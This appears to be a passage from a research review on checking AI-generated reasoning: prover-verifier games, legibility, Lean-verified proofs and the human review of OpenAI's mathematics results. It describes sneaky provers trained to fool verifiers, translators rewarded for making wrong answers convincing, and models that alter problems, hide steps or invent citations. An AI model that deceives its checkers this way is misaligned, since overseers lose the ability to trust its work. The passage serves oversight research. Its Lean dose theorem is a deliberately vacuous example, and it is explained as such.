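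The human evidence is therefore much stronger for ordinary mistakes than for deception. If the pilot's result is real, the game also produced a prover that was increasingly good at fooling people. Such a prover is useful for training critics, but dangerous if someone gives it the wrong instructions.

Other limits come from how the researchers chose and scored the solutions. They left out problems that a prover always or never solved, about a third of the total in each round. They also asked people to judge the whole solution. If they scored verdicts by the final answer, as their definition of correctness implies, they would have marked someone wrong for rejecting a solution that had a faulty step but the right answer.

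The study shows that training against a small model can help people check work that they could have done themselves with more time. The verifier was weaker than the prover because it had less ability, and the contractors were weaker mainly because they had too little time. An overseer reading an advanced proof may lack knowledge that a clear layout can't supply. In Carro and colleagues' debate experiment, weaker AI judges responded differently from people, so success with a model doesn't guarantee success with people on harder material.

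### Separating the solver from the writer

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable as well as correct. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the model reached about 60% accuracy when trained with the game and about 80% when rewarded for correctness alone. Part of that gap may exist because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it.

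Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, split these jobs between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They first train a solver to get the right answer, in any style, and then stop training it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check.

The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator should write a convincing solution with the same final answer as the solver's. The sneaky translator, which sees the true answer, should write a convincing solution with a different one. As before, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Under assumptions much like those of the earlier theorem, Kim and Lee prove that the game's equilibria are exactly the cases where the translator is faithful and checkable.

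They tested the method on school arithmetic with Llama 2 as solver and translator and a smaller Qwen model as verifier.

| System | Accuracy on 1,024 problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. That rate is less impressive given that the instructions told the translator which answer to write at the end. The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven, because the solver could reason at length before the translator wrote anything, while the ordinary prover had to write its explanation straight away. Kim and Lee mention that this difference could be another main cause of the gap.

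They did not test whether people could check the translations. They report, with examples, that the translations generally became shorter and better organized, but a shorter solution can be harder to check.

### Checkable but unfaithful translations

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. A translation can meet this standard with a different argument, a faulty argument or hardly any argument. In one of their examples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation gives the 42 and the 126, then ends with "Answer: 168" without showing the addition.

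The sneaky translation from the same round gives the same two numbers and ends with 126. The two solutions differ mainly in the last line, and a reader has to work out the missing step to tell which is right. The translator had instructions to explain every step, but its reward depended only on the final answer and the verifier's score.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses two ratings that would expose this problem. The first measures whether a person can follow the text, and the second, called coverage, measures whether the text contains every step needed to reach the answer. The faithful translation about the library is easy to follow but has incomplete coverage.

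A translation that replaces the solver's argument with a different one does no harm if the new argument is valid and the overseer only wants to know whether the conclusion is true. But if the solver used a bad method that happened to work this time, the translation would hide it.

The danger is greater when the solver is wrong. In the theoretical game, the faithful translator then has the same task as the sneaky one, which is to make a wrong answer convincing. Kim and Lee's actual reward is meant to discourage this by penalizing translations of wrong answers that score above average. But translations that score below average receive a flat penalty of 2, and in a batch of four, the penalty for scoring above average is always smaller than that. The translator therefore still does better by being slightly more convincing than average.

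Researchers could test whether the translation hides the solver's errors by planting one in the solver's solution, such as converting 60 inches to 6 feet, and checking whether it is still visible in the translation. They could then ask people to find the error in both versions. If people found it more often in the solver's untidy original, the translation would have made oversight worse.

### Rewarding the reasoning itself

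A proof has no final answer to compare with a known one, so a reward for proofs has to depend on the argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier trained on grades from mathematicians, who gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound logic but minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The verifier has to list the problems it finds before giving a grade.

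Another approach is to reward reasoning that a different model can use. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a model writes a solution, and the researchers cut it off at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through. The first model earns an extra reward if a second one can continue from there to the right answer. This discourages large leaps in reasoning. But the method has no sneaky role, so the second model gets no practice at rejecting misleading solutions.

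*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) examined how useful partial solutions are to weaker models, using 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 openly available models. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last in usefulness, and more accurate models tended to write slightly less useful traces (a correlation of −0.39). One clear exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, which was among the most accurate models and wrote the most useful traces, so a model can do well at both.

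On mathematics problems, weak models were also better at judging the traces that were more useful to them, but on graduate-level science questions this relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the weak models lacked the scientific knowledge to judge the traces, however well the steps were laid out. They also found that the scores of three reward models were almost unrelated to how useful a trace was, so training with such scores would probably not encourage usefulness.

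None of these results comes from human readers. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) reports a small study in which twenty volunteers compared a model's explanations of risky choices from before and after reinforcement learning, and tended to find the later ones more reasonable. So training on outcomes does not always make reasoning less appealing to people, but the volunteers only said which explanation they preferred.

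## Machine-checked proofs and what is left for people to read

People miss errors in arguments, and a model trained to satisfy a weaker model may learn to fool it. A proof assistant is a far more reliable checker, but it can only check proofs written in a formal language. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) explains how mathematicians use one called Lean. They enter a proof line by line, and Lean either accepts a line or reports an error. When there is nothing left to prove, it displays "No goals". Most proofs build on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that hundreds of contributors have written in Lean.

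A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every inference, so it makes no difference whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a technology company's blog post, warns that an author can add an extra axiom, which means assuming something instead of proving it, or leave a gap marked "sorry". A reader can find both with a simple command, but no command can check whether the formal statement means what the reader thinks it means.

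### A valid proof of an empty statement

Suppose an AI writes a program that calculates doses, and proves in Lean that it is safe for small patients:

```
-- Dose in milligrams for a weight in kilograms
def dose (weight : Nat) : Nat := 2 * weight

-- Patients under 40 kg get at most 10 mg
theorem small_patients (weight : Nat) (h : weight - 40 < 0) :
    dose weight ≤ 10 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero _)
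```

Lean accepts this proof, although the program would give a 30 kg child 60 mg. "Nat" stands for the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and subtraction in Nat stops at 0, so 30 − 40 is 0. No patient can meet the condition "weight − 40 < 0", so the theorem holds whatever dose the program gives. The last line of the proof shows only that the condition is impossible. The comment above the theorem describes what the author meant, but Lean ignores comments.

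If the condition were "weight < 40", the theorem would be false and Lean would reject every attempt to prove it. A reader who doesn't know how Lean subtracts could still find the problem by asking for an example of a patient who meets the condition. They could also ask the AI to prove the opposite, that these patients get more than 10 mg. If both proofs succeed, nobody meets the condition.

A formal statement can also be meaningful but narrower than its readers expect. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a Lean-checked proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that this proof covers versions of the problem with an outside force driving the fluid. People who mention the problem usually mean the version without such a force. The review that followed included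 comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim.

### A proof rewritten for people

Two OpenAI releases in 2026 took different approaches to checking. In May, the company announced that a model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points, among n points on a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. A scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős believed that no arrangement did much better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. For large enough n, this exceeds the conjectured limit.

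Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, published a simplified version of the proof that they had checked. Several of their choices make it easier to follow:

- They begin with a sketch and explain which ideas were already known, so that readers can concentrate on the new ones.
- They state two lemmas, show that the theorem follows from them and known results, and only then prove the lemmas. One lemma turns a number system with many elements of size 1 into a set of points with many unit distances. The other shows how to find many such elements.
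- The model's proof used many prime numbers and had to balance how many it used against another quantity. Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians, realized that a single prime was enough.
- They work through a case with particular primes, which gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin later improved this to 0.014, according to noze.

The complete argument takes a few pages for a reader with a semester or two of graduate algebraic number theory. Victor Wang, another of the mathematicians, writes that this made checking relatively smooth, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer argument in detail. This is one participant's impression, but it supports the idea that a writer can save readers' attention.

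The checkers also had the right expertise. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory it used, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Tim Gowers, another contributor to the paper, writes that he lacked the background to assess the details, so not all nine people named on the paper checked the proof independently.

Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor, warns against concluding too much from one success, because one success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one.

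Machine-checked versions followed. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents one in 14,831 lines of Lean. It assumes two older theorems, whose statements the researchers compared with the published sources by hand. On June 26, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided a newer model to a version that assumes only the axioms of mathematics, according to *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026).

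### Ten results with machine-checked proofs

In August, OpenAI released ten more results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the arguments using about $2,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's prices. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs.

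In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured how much of this release a person would need to read. The Lean proofs take up about 20.6 megabytes, 379 times the size of the twelve files that contain only the statements (about 55.6 kilobytes). Someone willing to trust Lean can skip the proofs and read the statements.

The statements are short but hard to read. They introduce 218 definitions of their own to support 38 theorem statements, so a reader has to compare each definition with the standard meaning of the term. The number varies widely:

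| Result | Local definitions |
|---|---|
| Spherical codes | 60 |
| Closest vector problem | 40 |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 22 |
| Multicolor Ramsey numbers | 3 |
| Non-sofic groups | 3 |

Kallel is a strategy consultant and El Louadi works at a management school, so the mathematical points in their account need checking. noze's description of the files matches theirs on three points: there are twelve main statements, the proofs use only Mathlib's three standard axioms, and OpenAI's records list the review status as "agent-reviewed". It does not include the size comparison or the count of definitions.

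Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, but they do not report how many of the 218 new definitions have an equivalent in Mathlib. Some of the new definitions were probably unavoidable. In September 2025, Kontorovich wrote that he could not even state most of the theorems that interested him in Lean, because existing libraries lacked the necessary material.

Kallel and El Louadi's account of the May release is less reliable. They write that five mathematicians digested the proof within a day of the announcement. But the published paper has nine authors, who saw the proof before the public did, and it cites a web page that they consulted on May 9, eleven days before the announcement. Their contrast between quick human checking in May and slow checking in August is therefore partly a contrast between private and public work.

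### How a formal statement can miss its target

Kallel and El Louadi also list six ways in which a formal statement can differ from the claim it is supposed to express.

| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| "For every" and "there is" in the wrong order | In work on the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, a constant could be different for each packing, although the intended claim needs one constant for all of them |
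| A substitute for the original claim | The same project proved a statement about finite containers instead of one about a limit, and people had to check that the original claim followed |
| Local definitions of standard terms | The 218 definitions in the August release |
| A narrower range of cases | The statement about Connes's conjecture defines one property using a restricted collection of mathematical spaces, which may or may not matter |
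| Doubt about whether a constructed object meets a condition | The dispute over Connes's conjecture |
| A special encoding of computation | The closest vector result uses its own definitions of a computer and of a class of hard problems |

Word order is easy to overlook. "For every patient there is a safe dose" allows each patient a different dose, while "there is a dose that is safe for every patient" requires one dose for everybody, and a hospital that confused the two could seriously harm patients.

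Kallel and El Louadi have not tested their list on a large collection of formal statements, and it has no separate category for conditions that can never be met, as in the dose example. It is still a useful checklist for someone who does not know where to start with a formal statement.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Groups are mathematical structures that often describe symmetries, and mathematicians can associate an algebra with each one. According to Connes's rigidity conjecture, two groups with the same algebra must be the same if both satisfy two technical conditions, known as ICC and property (T). OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by constructing infinitely many different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra.

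Within a day, a critic claimed that the groups did not satisfy the ICC condition. An OpenAI mathematician rejected the criticism, and others noticed an apparent error in it. The critic's institution appeared to exist only as a website, and the criticism looked machine-generated. Some people asked language models which side was right. When Kallel and El Louadi wrote about the dispute four weeks later, they considered it unresolved.

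Other evidence favors OpenAI, and some of it was already public when they wrote. Shuoxing Zhou's *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (2026) gives a different counterexample and describes OpenAI's groups as meeting both conditions. A paper hosted by Anthropic, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives another. Weisstein's entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, lists the conjecture as disproved by OpenAI's construction. The conjecture is false even without OpenAI's proof, but Zhou's paper supplies only a pair of groups, so it does not reproduce the stronger claim about infinitely many.

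The Lean proof should have narrowed the dispute from the start to whether a definition was wrong or Lean had a bug. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. Lean accepted a proof that groups meeting the statement's conditions exist. If the definitions are right, any such groups disprove the conjecture, so the theorem doesn't depend on whether the manuscript's own argument about ICC is sound, or even on whether its groups are exactly the ones in the Lean proof.

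Kallel and El Louadi conclude that a reader could not settle this kind of doubt from the statement alone. That seems wrong for a claim that something exists, though it would be right for a claim about a particular object. For example, someone asking whether a certain hospital program is safe needs to know that the proof is about that program.

### What human reviewers found

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten results, at least one for each. No reported error in a main result held up under further scrutiny. Some assessments compared the manuscripts with the Lean statements, so people had begun the work that Kallel and El Louadi believed nobody had done.

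One apparent error came from the software that extracted the text from the PDF. A condition in the chapter on quantum games concerned the probability of losing, which the manuscript marked with a bar over a letter. The software dropped the bar, which turned the condition into one about the probability of winning. The reviewers' objection was plausible for the altered formula, and they withdrew it when they looked at the original typesetting.

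One reviewer of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture asked for minor revisions and another for major ones, because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check. Neither found an error. Since Lean has checked a formal version of the theorem, the complaint is mainly about whether people can follow the manuscript.

Later research supports some of the other results. The August release showed that it is hard to approximate solutions to the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, to within a factor of n^(1/400). A later paper by Song raised the factor to nearly n^(1/8). Ruling out a looser approximation also rules out a tighter one, so Song's result implies the earlier one if both papers define the problem in the same way.

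The audit has several limits. The assessments differ in depth, and the 18 documents should not be counted as 18 independent reviewers. Sienicki and Sienicki contributed to the assessments, including the mistaken objection. The reviewers knew of no planted errors, so we can't tell from their reports how many errors they would have caught in a flawed set of proofs.

### Using AI to decide what experts read

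Most AI-written proofs have no formal version, and experts can't read them all. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which one AI agent writes a proof and separate agents check it without seeing how the writer arrived at it. Experts supplied 18 research problems with no known solution. In one set-up, the system wrote 214 candidate proofs and its checkers accepted 17. The experts agreed that all 17 were correct.

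Reading only the 17 accepted proofs would cut an expert's reading by 92%. Although all 17 were correct, this does not establish that the checkers are always right. If each accepted proof had a 16% chance of being wrong, all 17 would still be correct about 1 time in 20. The system solved only five of the 18 problems, so many of the 17 were probably different proofs of the same results, which weakens the evidence. Experts would also have to read some of the 197 rejected proofs to learn how many were false alarms. By contrast, Li and colleagues' first AI check of proofs from Euclid missed many errors.

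An and colleagues found that models sometimes changed the problem without flagging it, for example by adding an assumption or proving only a special case. Such a proof can be correct and still fail to answer the question. Their system therefore compares the problem in the proof with the original, word by word. It also checks each citation against the exact statement in its source, because models often made up theorems or misquoted them.

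The models tended to explain easy steps at length and gloss over hard ones with phrases such as "clearly, X holds". The system requires the writer to mark its key original steps, and the checkers enforce this. A human reader could use the same marks to decide where to spend time, provided someone other than the writer has confirmed that they are in the right places.

*RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, in which an AI critic checks whether a proof has adopted the intended reading of the problem or one that makes it too easy. On each of two sets of research problems, experts judged eight of the system's ten solutions correct. Such a critic may help with the part of checking that Lean can't do, but it can misread a problem in the same way as the AI that solved it.

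### Machine-checked software

The same questions arise when AI proves that a program is safe. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, it first had to fix bugs.

One of the guarantees covers test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip. These programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as they run as a single thread, doing one thing at a time. This guarantee is much stronger than an ordinary test, which checks only the inputs someone tried. But it does not cover larger inputs, programs that use the library differently, or mistakes other than memory errors, such as calculating the wrong dose.

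The person relying on such a proof needs to read its specification, the formal description of what the program must do. Specifications are easy to get wrong. For example, one for sorting a list might require only that the output be in order. A program that deletes the list would satisfy it, because an empty list is in order. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

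Kallel and El Louadi recommend making specification review a named job, with time set aside for it. They describe this work as scarce, expert and unrewarded, and expect that otherwise it will not get done and nobody will notice.

### Does trust depend on readers?

Kontorovich gives a good argument for relying on formal proof. He imagines an AI that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, of which 99 are correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to check all 100 to find the wrong one. He would gladly use an AI that wrote only ten papers a year if each came with a formal proof and he could read the formal statements well enough to know that they meant what he wanted, so only the statements would need to be readable.

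DeMillo and Lipton, whose 2026 essay objects to mass releases of AI-written mathematics, defended a different view in 1979 with Alan Perlis. According to Kallel and El Louadi, they argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which many people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it. Computer-checked proofs about programs, they said, were too long and dull for anyone to read, so people could not come to trust them this way.

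Experience with proof assistants has weakened this argument. Social processes miss errors too, as Lamport found when he rewrote proofs that had convinced him and presumably the referees. Lean checks steps that no reader would have the patience to check. But part of the argument still holds, because people's trust in Lean itself depends on a social process. Many people have read, used and corrected Mathlib's definitions. Readers can rely on that scrutiny when a theorem is stated entirely with those definitions, but if it depends on 22 new definitions, somebody needs to read them.

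In 1988, James Fetzer raised a different objection, that a formal proof can establish how formal objects are related but not whether they match anything outside the formal system, such as the behavior of a physical computer. Kallel and El Louadi apply this to mathematics. To check by machine that a formal statement matches an informal question, someone would first have to write the question formally, and the same doubt would then arise about that version. At some point, a person has to judge whether the formal statement means what people intended.

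Human judgment is therefore necessary, but it can be made easier. Two people could write the formal statement separately and have Lean check that their versions are equivalent. If one of them wrote "weight − 40 < 0" and the other wrote "weight < 40", the check would fail and they would find the problem. Both might still misunderstand the question in the same way, so their agreement is evidence that the statement is correct but doesn't prove it.

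Readable proofs remain valuable even when nobody needs them to establish that a theorem is true. Someone who reads a proof usually notices if the statement makes no sense, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that this check disappears when people stop reading. Other researchers also need to understand a proof to build on it. Weisstein's *Soficity Conjecture* lists two later papers that construct more groups of the kind OpenAI's model found in August.

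### Helping people check a formal statement

It is safest for a person to write the formal statement before the AI begins the proof. In the August release, the model wrote the formal versions itself. An AI that writes both the statement and the proof can make its task easier by changing the statement, whether or not anyone intended this.

For a stricter check, Lean's *Comparator* tests whether a submitted proof establishes a separate, trusted statement. It can also use a second kernel in case the first has a bug. Johan Commelin, replying to Hatfield (2026) in an online forum for Lean users, called Comparator the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs. In a benchmark run by Lean, people write the trusted statements once, and a solution counts only if Comparator accepts it.

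The statement should be in its own short file and use standard definitions wherever possible. The rules for new problems on Lean's leaderboard are a reasonable model. Under those rules, people should be able to state a problem mostly with existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of additional material. When a new definition is unavoidable, the author should explain why the library version is unsuitable.

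Each new definition should come with test cases that Lean can check. The ICC condition requires a group to be infinite, so the author could prove that a finite group fails it and that a well-known ICC group passes. A definition that misclassifies a familiar example must be wrong, although one that passes can still be wrong elsewhere. The author should also prove that at least one example meets all the theorem's conditions at once, which would have exposed the empty statement about small patients. As with generic proofs, the reader should choose some of the examples.

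A companion document in ordinary language can put each part of the formal statement next to its meaning, then sketch the proof and list the results the proof assumes. Software should copy the formal text into the companion. Readers should also have the original typeset file, because a lost bar or minus sign can reverse the meaning of a formula. The companion should name the person who compared the formal statement with the claim and describe what they checked.

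Overseers could practice on statements with known faults. An organization could take correct statement files and alter some of them, either by changing "weight < 40" to "weight − 40 < 0" or by swapping the order of "for every" and "there is". It could then ask people to find any faulty line, and compare false acceptances, false alarms and reading times with and without the test cases and the companion.
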